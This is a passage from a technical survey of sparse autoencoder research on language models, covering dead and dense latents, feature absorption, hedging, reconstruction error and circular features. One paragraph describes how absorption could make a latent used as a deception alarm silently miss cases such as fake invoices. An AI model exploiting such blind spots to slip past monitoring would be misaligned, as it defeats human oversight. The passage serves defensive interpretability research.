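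Nanda's replication fitted this judgement less well. More than half of the latents in his SAE belonged to such a cluster, with densities below 10⁻⁴. That cutoff would also have included Bricken's interpretable hump, so the cluster is identified by the gap in the histogram rather than by a particular density. Nearly all of the cluster's latents had almost the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired together. When Nanda trained another SAE from a different random start, the same direction appeared, which suggested to him that it was a true property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to this direction, and a cluster still formed around a new shared direction.

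Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan reported in Anthropic's February 2024 notes that the latents in the cluster put almost all of their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents also put weight on these neurons, but they have large weights on other neurons too. The researchers think that the cluster's latents never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fires, training pushes its activation down and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.

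The weakly active neurons are an exception because the SAE subtracts a constant vector, b_d, from its input. If a neuron is nearly always close to 0 and b_d subtracts 0.2 from it, the encoder receives about −0.2 from that neuron on every input. A weight of 1 on the neuron then lowers the latent's reading by about 0.2 every time, just as a lower bias would. Training quietens useless latents both by lowering their biases and by raising their weights on these neurons, so they all drift in the same direction.

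This would explain why the direction came back with a new seed, since Nanda's SAEs were trained on the same transformer, with the same weakly active neurons. It might also explain why forbidding the direction didn't help, because other combinations of those neurons could do the same job. The team presents its results as preliminary, and it only partly checked the hypothesis about training behind this explanation. Still, the explanation accounts for the cluster's strangest properties without assuming that the transformer represents anything along that direction.

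The cluster is thus a real example of separately trained SAEs making the same mistake, because the same training procedure was applied to the same quiet neurons. The latents' decoder directions revealed the mistake, since they were random and so had no consistent relation to what the latents detected.

The histograms for Gao and colleagues' SAEs had only one hump, roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale. Their extra loss term probably helps explain this, because it starts to revive any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens, which is where Bricken's left hump was. But the problem can return when very few latents are allowed to be active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data and finds many dead latents in two newer types of SAE at about 15 active latents per input, even with the extra loss term. These latents do fire occasionally, but far too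 rarely for the training procedure to count them as alive. Since no language model is involved, this supports the view that near-dead latents come from training.

### Latents that fire on a third of all tokens

A latent that is active on 40% of tokens is much harder to reconcile with the method. At the same activation strength, it incurs 40,000 times the sparsity penalty of a latent with a density of 10⁻⁵. In a TopK SAE, it takes up one of the k places on 40% of tokens. Training keeps such a latent only if it greatly reduces reconstruction error. Superposition also gives no obvious reason to expect many of these latents. Up to an unknown constant, the compressed sensing bound described earlier allows fewer than three features per dimension when each is active on 40% of inputs.

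Researchers at first mostly treated dense latents as faults. In early 2024, Anthropic tried to cure shrinkage with a different sparsity penalty. For a latent with activation x, the new penalty was

(A/B) · tanh(Bx)

which rises like the usual penalty when x is small but levels off when x is large, so strong activations have little reason to shrink. SAEs with this penalty reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, and the team traced this to many high-density latents, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. The simplest explanation was that the new penalty pushed too weakly on strong activations, but then a larger penalty should have removed the dense latents, and it didn't. The team dropped the approach.

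Gao's team examined the densest latents in several SAEs on GPT-2 Small and found the same ones each time. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. The next fired on about 35% and was more active near the beginning. The third responded to the first token of the text, where its value was nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. A fourth, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetition, such as lists of dates or chess notation. Some of these were paired with another latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction and seemed to mean nothing. The team guessed that these opposing latents were a failure of optimisation and cancelled out activations that should not have occurred.

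In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith published a note on removing high-density latents from SAEs. Later that year, Rajamanoharan co-wrote a paper that argued against dismissing these latents.

### Removing the directions and training again

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They trained a TopK SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, set the model's activations to zero within the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents came from the training procedure alone, the new SAE should have produced a fresh set of them. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE.

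The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the control still had many. The result was similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled early in training, whereas the number in the ultralow-density cluster fell with further training.

Nanda ran a similar experiment on that cluster, but he restricted the SAE's weights, whereas Sun's team altered the data. His latents came back in a new direction, while most of theirs did not come back. The Sun team's result is good evidence that dense latents depend on something particular in the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. The dense subspace presumably also contains much more of the activations' variation than the control subspace, so removing it leaves less for any frequently active latent to reconstruct. A control that removed an equal amount of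 variation would have been a stricter test.

Sun and colleagues also explained why some latents have opposite partners. A latent's activation can't be negative, so if a quantity varies in both directions along a line, the SAE needs two latents, one for each side. To find such pairs, the team multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoders by that of their decoders, and scored each latent by its highest product with any other. For example, similarities of −0.95 and −0.98 give a product of 0.93. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, in both GPT-2 and Gemma. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the team found none. The partner that seemed meaningless to Gao's team could therefore represent the other side of the same quantity. Gao's latents for early and late positions may well be such a pair.

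### What the dense latents track

Sun's team then sorted dense latents from a public collection of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, using an automatic test for each.

| Kind | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
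| Context-binding | Which of two topics in the current text is active | Over 75% of successful changes of topic follow the latent that was pushed |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the encoder's weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
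| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

It makes sense for some of these latents to be dense. Position within a sentence, for instance, is always relevant because it affects whether a full stop comes next. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the team had inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs and not just the newline character.

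The best evidence that the network uses a dense direction comes from the nullspace latents. At the end of a transformer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and some directions in the stream barely affect those scores. Just before that, a normalisation step divides the stream by its overall size. If the part that affects the scores has size 3 and the rest has size 0, the first part becomes 3/3 = 1. If the rest has size 4, the total size is 5 and the first part becomes 3/5 = 0.6. All the scores then move closer together and the model's prediction is less certain. A model can therefore regulate its confidence by writing in a direction that barely affects the scores directly. When Sun's team removed the direction of one pair of nullspace latents, the model's predictions became more certain. When they repeated this with the normalisation held fixed,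 most of the effect disappeared. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on certainty, so this explanation doesn't cover all of them.

The context-binding latents are the most surprising. One pair in a middle layer distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team pushed the model's activations towards one side of the pair and let the model continue the text. A second language model then judged which side the continuation resembled. It found 4% of cases unclear when it saw examples of each side from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun's team suggests that the direction works like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is current, but concedes that it might instead track one abstract property that nobody has managed to describe.

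The six kinds explain less than half of the dense latents. The thresholds are also the team's own choices, and the 10% cutoff splits some families that seem to belong together. For example, a latent for tokens starting with "r" fired on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "br" fired on only 0.6%. The team acknowledges that some of the unexplained latents may be blurred mixtures of many sparse features.

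### Must features be sparse?

Neither dead latents nor the ultralow-density cluster gave researchers a reason to change the unit of analysis. A latent that never fires is a wasted dictionary entry, and one that fires at random moments along a meaningless direction is hardly better. Changes in training reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

Dense latents count against the claim that all of a network's features are sparse, but not against superposition. In Elhage's toy model, a feature that was always active could have its own dimension while the rare features shared the others. At the late layer of Gemma that Sun's team studied, roughly a hundred of some 16,000 latents were dense, few enough to leave room for sparse features too.

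Features that are active on nearly every token cause more trouble for the SAE as a method, because it relies on sparsity to choose between possible sets of directions. If two features are this dense, their true directions give barely sparser activations than any other two directions in the same plane. Sun's team found a possible case of this in the latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Many of them correlated with both distances and may be mixtures of the two. An SAE can therefore correctly identify a dense subspace but misidentify the individual features in it. The team suggests SAEs that set aside some capacity for dense subspaces, or methods that look for sparsity in the network's weights instead of its activations.

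If the context-binding latents do act as registers, they would be an anomaly for treating a learned direction as a basic unit. Labelling a latent assumes that its direction means the same thing in every text, but a register's contents change from one text to the next. A researcher would need to know what a text had stored there to interpret the activation. The evidence so far comes from a handful of pairs in one model, and nobody can yet rule out a fixed but obscure meaning.

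## 2024–2026: general latents with unexplained gaps

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic-script latent failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic prefix meaning "the", in a random sample of text. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those five places. A third fired on the first token of characters that the tokeniser had split in two, while the main latent fired only on the second.

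They reported this but did not treat it as a problem. They wrote that such gaps were rare and that the activity of another latent often explained them. Over 40 million tokens, the main latent still had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple score for Arabic script. They cared most about specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when the latent fires, because polysemantic neurons lack it. Sensitivity, meaning that the latent usually fires when the concept is present, came second. This order made sense for researchers who wanted to get away from neurons that fire for too many things, but it made it easy to overlook latents that fire for too few.

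### Spelling as a test

To find out how often a latent misses cases, researchers need a concept whose instances they can list. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used the first letter of a word. The researchers showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

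They compared probes and latents by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases on which the latent fires):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that fires only on S words, but on just half of them, has an F1 score of 2 · 1 · 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have precise latents that missed many words, while SAEs with many active latents tended to have latents that caught more words but were less precise. The probes were trained on labelled examples, so their lead alone proves little. The words the latents missed were more informative.

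In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe for words starting with S classified "short" correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is on S words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

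The team then ablated each latent on "short" and measured how much the model's preference for S over other letters fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. The model's spelling therefore depended on the "starts with S" part of a latent that would naturally be labelled "short". Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption.

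To measure how common absorption was, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on the small language models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where absorption is split between two latents or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention heads have copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating the word changes little.

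Feature splitting can look similar but does less harm. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they covered the letter, and the rule dividing them was obvious. But nothing about latent 6510 suggests that "short" is an exception. The Arabic gap also looks like absorption, but confirming that would take a similar ablation.

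### Why training prefers the gap

Suppose the feature "starts with S" (the parent) has direction p and "short" (the child) has direction c. These are perpendicular unit vectors, and c never occurs without p. Most S words then produce the activation p, and "short" produces p + c. An SAE can represent these activations with one latent for each feature, or it can give the child latent the merged direction (p + c)/√2.

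| On the input p + c | Separate latents | Merged child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's activation | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent's activation | 1 | √2 |
| L1 penalty, in units of λ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

This is the same saving that leads an SAE to merge "blue" and "square", but here the parent latent remains for the other S words and must not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would include p twice. An encoder can easily do this by taking the dot product of the activation vector with p − c, which gives 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c.

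Training can also reach the merged solution gradually. Let the child latent take over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, so that it points along c + δp and the parent latent's activation drops to 1 − δ. With directions of length 1, the penalty on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. It falls all the way while the reconstruction stays exact, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for SAEs whose directions can have any length, in which the penalty falls from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, and the team found absorption in a small experiment with that type too.

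The saving depends on the child feature c implying its parent p. If c often occurred alone, the merged latent would add p in cases where it was absent. The team tested this with a toy model of four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the child could occur only with its parent, the parent's latent had a gap where the child was present. When the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the gap was partial, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 with both features present.

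### What good scores hide

SAE developers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. Absorption makes an SAE score better on this comparison because it lowers the number of active latents without changing the error. Inspecting a latent's strongest examples doesn't reveal absorption either, because they leave out the inputs where the latent should have fired but didn't. For latent 6510, they would be a convincing list of words that start with S.

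This matters most if someone uses a single latent as an alarm. In a hypothetical case, a latent that seems to mark attempts to deceive users may not activate on any fake invoices if they are common enough to have a latent of their own. Lowering the alarm's threshold would not help, because the activation is zero, and neither would checking more invoices. Monitoring the invoice latent as well would fix the problem, but the researcher would have to know that it had absorbed the deception direction, and a cosine similarity like 0.12 would be easy to miss in a search. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids the problem if the examples include fake invoices. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a latent has to track the whole concept.

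Changing the model's behaviour through one latent was also unreliable. The team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the one for another letter. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. It worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the larger ones. Absorption would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause.

### Nested dictionaries

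Making the SAE smaller or less sparse reduced absorption but did not remove it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective instead. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to rebuild the activation vector without the others, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

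L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the parent latent is in the smallest group and the child latent is not. On the input p + c, the smallest group has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires, because c is missing, and 2 if it stays silent. The gap now has a cost.

On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the standard SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the standard SAE explained 72%, so a comparison based only on reconstruction would have favored the standard SAE despite its higher absorption rate. The Matryoshka SAE also took about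 50% longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female names and words such as "she" and "girl". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one without these gaps.

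These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2024. The 2025 test comes from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. SAEBench measures how much another latent contributes along the probe's direction and doesn't ablate anything (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). The two SAEs can still be compared fairly with each other, since the same test applies to both.

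### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found another problem with Matryoshka SAEs. The smallest group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a very narrow SAE. When a narrow SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature mixes in part of the other, which they called hedging.

Their simplest example has one latent and two features. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along p, its squared error is 0 on the first kind of input and 1 on the second, so the average is 0.1. If it tilts towards the child, with about 0.3 of c for each unit of p, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.45, and the average is

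0.3 · 0.084 + 0.1 · 0.445 ≈ 0.070

The loss is 30% lower with the wrong direction. Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the best solution back to p in the tests.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features that have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

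To look for hedging in SAEs trained on language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a finished SAE and trained it further, alongside an unaltered copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent, so their directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. They did, and the shift was by far the largest in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents. It shrank as width grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. In one case, a single added latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

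Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the team tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. With five groups, each weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, the smallest has a weight of about 0.32. The reweighted SAE outperformed both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several SAEBench tests. One test kept improving at higher weights, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In a toy model whose three child features occurred at very different rates, no single weight could make the effects cancel for all three. The best weight left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

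### Later repairs

Several methods since 2025 add structure to the SAE or alter its training data. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds an SAE with top-level and low-level latents and penalizes what the top level fails to reconstruct by itself, so that general latents have to mean something on their own. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text and reports consistently less absorption on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

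The penalty in *C²R* acts on latents' activations across inputs and is meant to reduce both absorption and splitting. Its derivation depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs its developers checked, and most of the exceptions had very little absorption. The penalty can be combined with OrtSAE, an earlier method that constrains the decoder's weights.

Absorption tests on Gemma depend on concepts that researchers choose. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this by using artificial data whose features are known and include hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best, but SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstructed the data best. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each fitting what the earlier ones left unexplained.

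The evidence from real models remains narrow. *Tree SAE* (2026), another method for hierarchical features, still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds tests on families of concepts. First letters are easy to label, but they are unusual parent concepts, so an absorption rate of 0.05 for spelling is weak evidence of how often a latent for fraud or illness would miss a case.

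### Whether the direction is at fault

In the toy model, features are directions by construction and the SAE still absorbs one, so absorption can occur even when directions are exactly the right unit. The experiment on "short" is stronger evidence that directions are not at fault, because it concerns a real model. Removing the probe's direction from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on spelling, so Gemma evidently used a "starts with S" direction even for the word on which the SAE's S latent did not activate. Bussmann and colleagues also note that a simple change in training substantially reduced absorption, and conclude that such faults are "artifacts of myopic training objectives".

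A critic could reply that researchers can't study directions without a way to find them. Probes need labels, and SAEs avoid labels only by relying on sparsity. If sparsity is misleading wherever one concept implies another, which is nearly everywhere in language, then defenders of learned directions need a different criterion. Hedging makes this harder because the reconstruction term causes it, so it would remain even with a perfect replacement for the sparsity penalty. The repairs have also reduced absorption without eliminating it, which is some evidence against treating learned directions as the basic unit.

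Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give the critic some support. They ask when an SAE does better with one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, than with latents for apple, banana and pear. This is almost the reverse of the failure on "short", since here the parent replaces the children, though they also call it absorption. Each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length α, and the SAE pays λ for every active latent. If k children are active, separate latents cost λk with no error. A single parent latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

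λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.25 for five. With one active child, using the parent latent never lowers the loss.

In SAEs on Pythia 160M, the similarity of parent and child directions to the SAE's latents followed the predicted order across families of nouns, including families that the team had set aside for a final test. In those held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in the two layers the team focused on. But pushing the model's activations along a family's parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount as pushing them along a child direction. This shows that the family's subspace matters, but it doesn't single out one parent direction. The team had originally planned to score individual latents and switched to families after finding that family size dominated the scores,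 so a replication by another group would be useful.

On balance, the training objective explains absorption better, if the objective is taken to include the reconstruction term and dictionary size as well as the sparsity penalty. *HiPACE* casts doubt on whether every parent concept has a single direction, but it doesn't overturn the "short" experiment, in which a single direction did carry the effect. Because of absorption, a latent's label can't be read as a rule that holds on every input, although many uses of SAEs had assumed it could.

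### Data first, then toy models

Measurements on trained models revealed absorption. It was visible in the Arabic latent in 2023, and Chanin and colleagues cite several teams that had already found latents failing to activate in more cases than expected. These observations became an anomaly when a probe, used as an outside standard, showed that the information was present where the latent did not activate. A toy model was then used to explain the result. Changing only whether one feature implied another isolated the cause, which would have been very hard to do in Gemma. A four-feature toy model of this kind could have revealed absorption as early as 2022, but only if it included a feature that implied another.

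The toy model played a larger role with hedging, at least in the order in which Chanin and colleagues present it. It implied that old latents should shift along the directions of newly added ones, and the latents in SAEs trained on Gemma then did.

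## 2023–2026: the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders leave out

Absorption concerns which latents fire. Even if every latent fired exactly where its label suggests, an SAE's rebuilt vector x̂ would still differ from the real activation vector x. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report its size relative to how much the activations vary, as the fraction of variance unexplained:

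FVU = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs x̄ has an FVU of 1. If a network's activations are sums of sparse directions, the error should shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows, and any remaining error at a given size should come from features too rare to have a latent.

The error e limits what researchers can learn from latents. Switching latents off or turning them up doesn't change e, so graphs of how latents influence one another need separate "error nodes" for it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses SAEs to study how models settle on a language to write in, measures how closely the reconstruction x̂ matches x by length, as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖. Squared error makes the gap look smaller. If x has length 10 and e has length 3, the squared error is 9% of the squared length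 of x, but e is 30% as long as x.

### How much worse the model predicts

To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure its loss on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues expressed the result in 2023 as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Replacing a layer's output with zeros raises the model's loss. Using an SAE's reconstructions instead of zeros eliminated 79% of that increase for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents.

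The team warned readers not to take these numbers at face value. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more latents than the last. Their own figures fit this, since the last 15 points took 32 times as many latents. Loss recovered also includes the contribution of latents that no one can explain, and the team doubted that all the latents were interpretable. They suspected that some still mixed meanings at low activations.

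The zero baseline can also make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 2.5 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers 9.5/10 = 95% of the loss, yet the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Zeroing the residual stream is especially destructive because it removes everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Bricken's team zeroed only an MLP layer, which probably made their figures less inflated than later ones for the residual stream.

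In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. With their 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the older measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so both figures can be true, but a reader who saw only the 98.2% would think the SAE had captured nearly everything.

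A small reconstruction error wouldn't prove that latents are the right unit, because SAEs can score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. An error that persists however large the dictionary grows is more informative, because it needs an explanation.

### An error that levels off

Gao's team trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a power law to the error. In a plain power law, every tenfold increase in latents cuts the error by the same factor, and enough latents would remove it entirely. The fit improved substantially when they added a constant that no number of latents removes, which they had not been sure they should expect. Their formula for n latents, of which k are active at once, is

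L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Because n doesn't appear in the second term, that term sets a floor. The formula gives these errors, where 1 is the error from always guessing the mean:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 128 active latents, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes about two thirds of the error above the floor, but total error falls only from 0.34 to 0.23.

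The floor is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained an SAE large enough to reach it. A second, very slow power law would look almost the same over the sizes that researchers have tried. Gao's team suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure than sparse directions. In the extreme case, part of the activations might be unstructured noise, and making an SAE larger would reduce the resulting error only very slowly. If the floor comes from noise that the network doesn't use, it would be harmless.

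### Compared with random errors

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small's residual stream with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. For each replacement he measured the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the change. Loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so it wouldn't change if a replacement shifted the remaining probability from sensible words to nonsense. Depending on the layer, the SAE's errors changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as random errors did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological, and the result puzzled other researchers because it suggested that SAEs systematically missed things that affect the model's predictions.

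Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned the comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a randomly chosen direction consists mostly of ones in which they hardly vary, to which the model is less sensitive. For a fairer baseline, they drew two artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. They also tried differences between two real activations. An earlier study had instead moved the original activation towards another, which partly subtracts the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction alone changes the output a lot.

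Against the new baselines, the SAE's errors mostly stopped looking unusual. At layer 6, the errors of SAEs with different numbers of active latents had almost the same effect as the baseline, though the match varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim studied only GPT-2 Small and mainly compared averages. Still, much of the apparent anomaly came from comparing the errors with the wrong kind of random perturbation. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, so is the difference between two activations. An SAE that simply lacked some ordinary features would make errors with about this effect, so the finding doesn't count against directions as the unit.

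Real activations tend to lie on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding up SAE latents. Copying the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made these activations more realistic, but they still had no plateaus. The experiment doesn't show whether the latents lacked something or the researchers combined them in ways that the network does not.

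### Errors that larger dictionaries repeat

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, the part of each activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these vectors to predict each error from its activation vector, then tested the predictions on the rest.

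Across all the models, layers and SAEs, a linear function of x explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error, but only between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. If an SAE has no latent for some direction, e includes the component of x along that direction, which a linear map can predict from x. Errors that arise when a latent switches on at the wrong moment depend on x in a more complicated way. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, since an SAE that outputs 0.9x has an error of 0.1x, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity with x of only about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the main cause.

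The team then split the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the nonlinear remainder. Wider SAEs had a smaller linear part, as one would expect if that part contains features that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers, for a fixed number of active latents, the nonlinear part was about the same share of the variance at every dictionary size. At other layers it seemed to shrink a little in wider SAEs, though the researchers had few SAEs to compare there.

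Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well, though less accurately as the difference in size grew. This is some evidence against the idea that the error comes only from missing rare features. If it did, larger dictionaries should remove the error on some tokens and leave it unchanged on others, but the common factor suggests that the error shrinks by a similar proportion on every token.

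To test whether the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part, the team took an SAE whose error was split about equally between the two and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear part, and automatic scoring rated its latents about 5 points less interpretable. These differences are too small to be certain that the two parts are separate kinds of error.

 

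Both parts hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is noise that the network ignores.

### Days of the week in a circle

SAEs may miss features that need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a two-dimensional feature is reducible to simpler ones. It is reducible if its two coordinates are statistically independent after some rotation, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or if it consists of separate features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circular feature meets neither condition, since each coordinate nearly determines the other under any rotation.

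To find such features, the team grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. A circle lets a model add days by rotation, a shortcut that seven unrelated directions would not offer. Each day takes up 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so if Monday is at 0, Saturday is at 257.1, and rotating another 102.9 degrees for two days leads back to Monday.

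To represent a continuous circle accurately, an SAE needs either many latents or more than one active at a time. If points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one latent may be active at a time, the average squared error is about 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16. Adding latents keeps reducing the error but never brings it to zero. If two latents may be active, four are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of these two strategies in real SAEs.

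### What a manifold does to scaling

A circle is a simple case of a feature manifold, a curved line or surface along which a network represents a quantity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what manifolds would do to SAEs as they grow. In their model, training divides N latents among features so as to minimise the total loss

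Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

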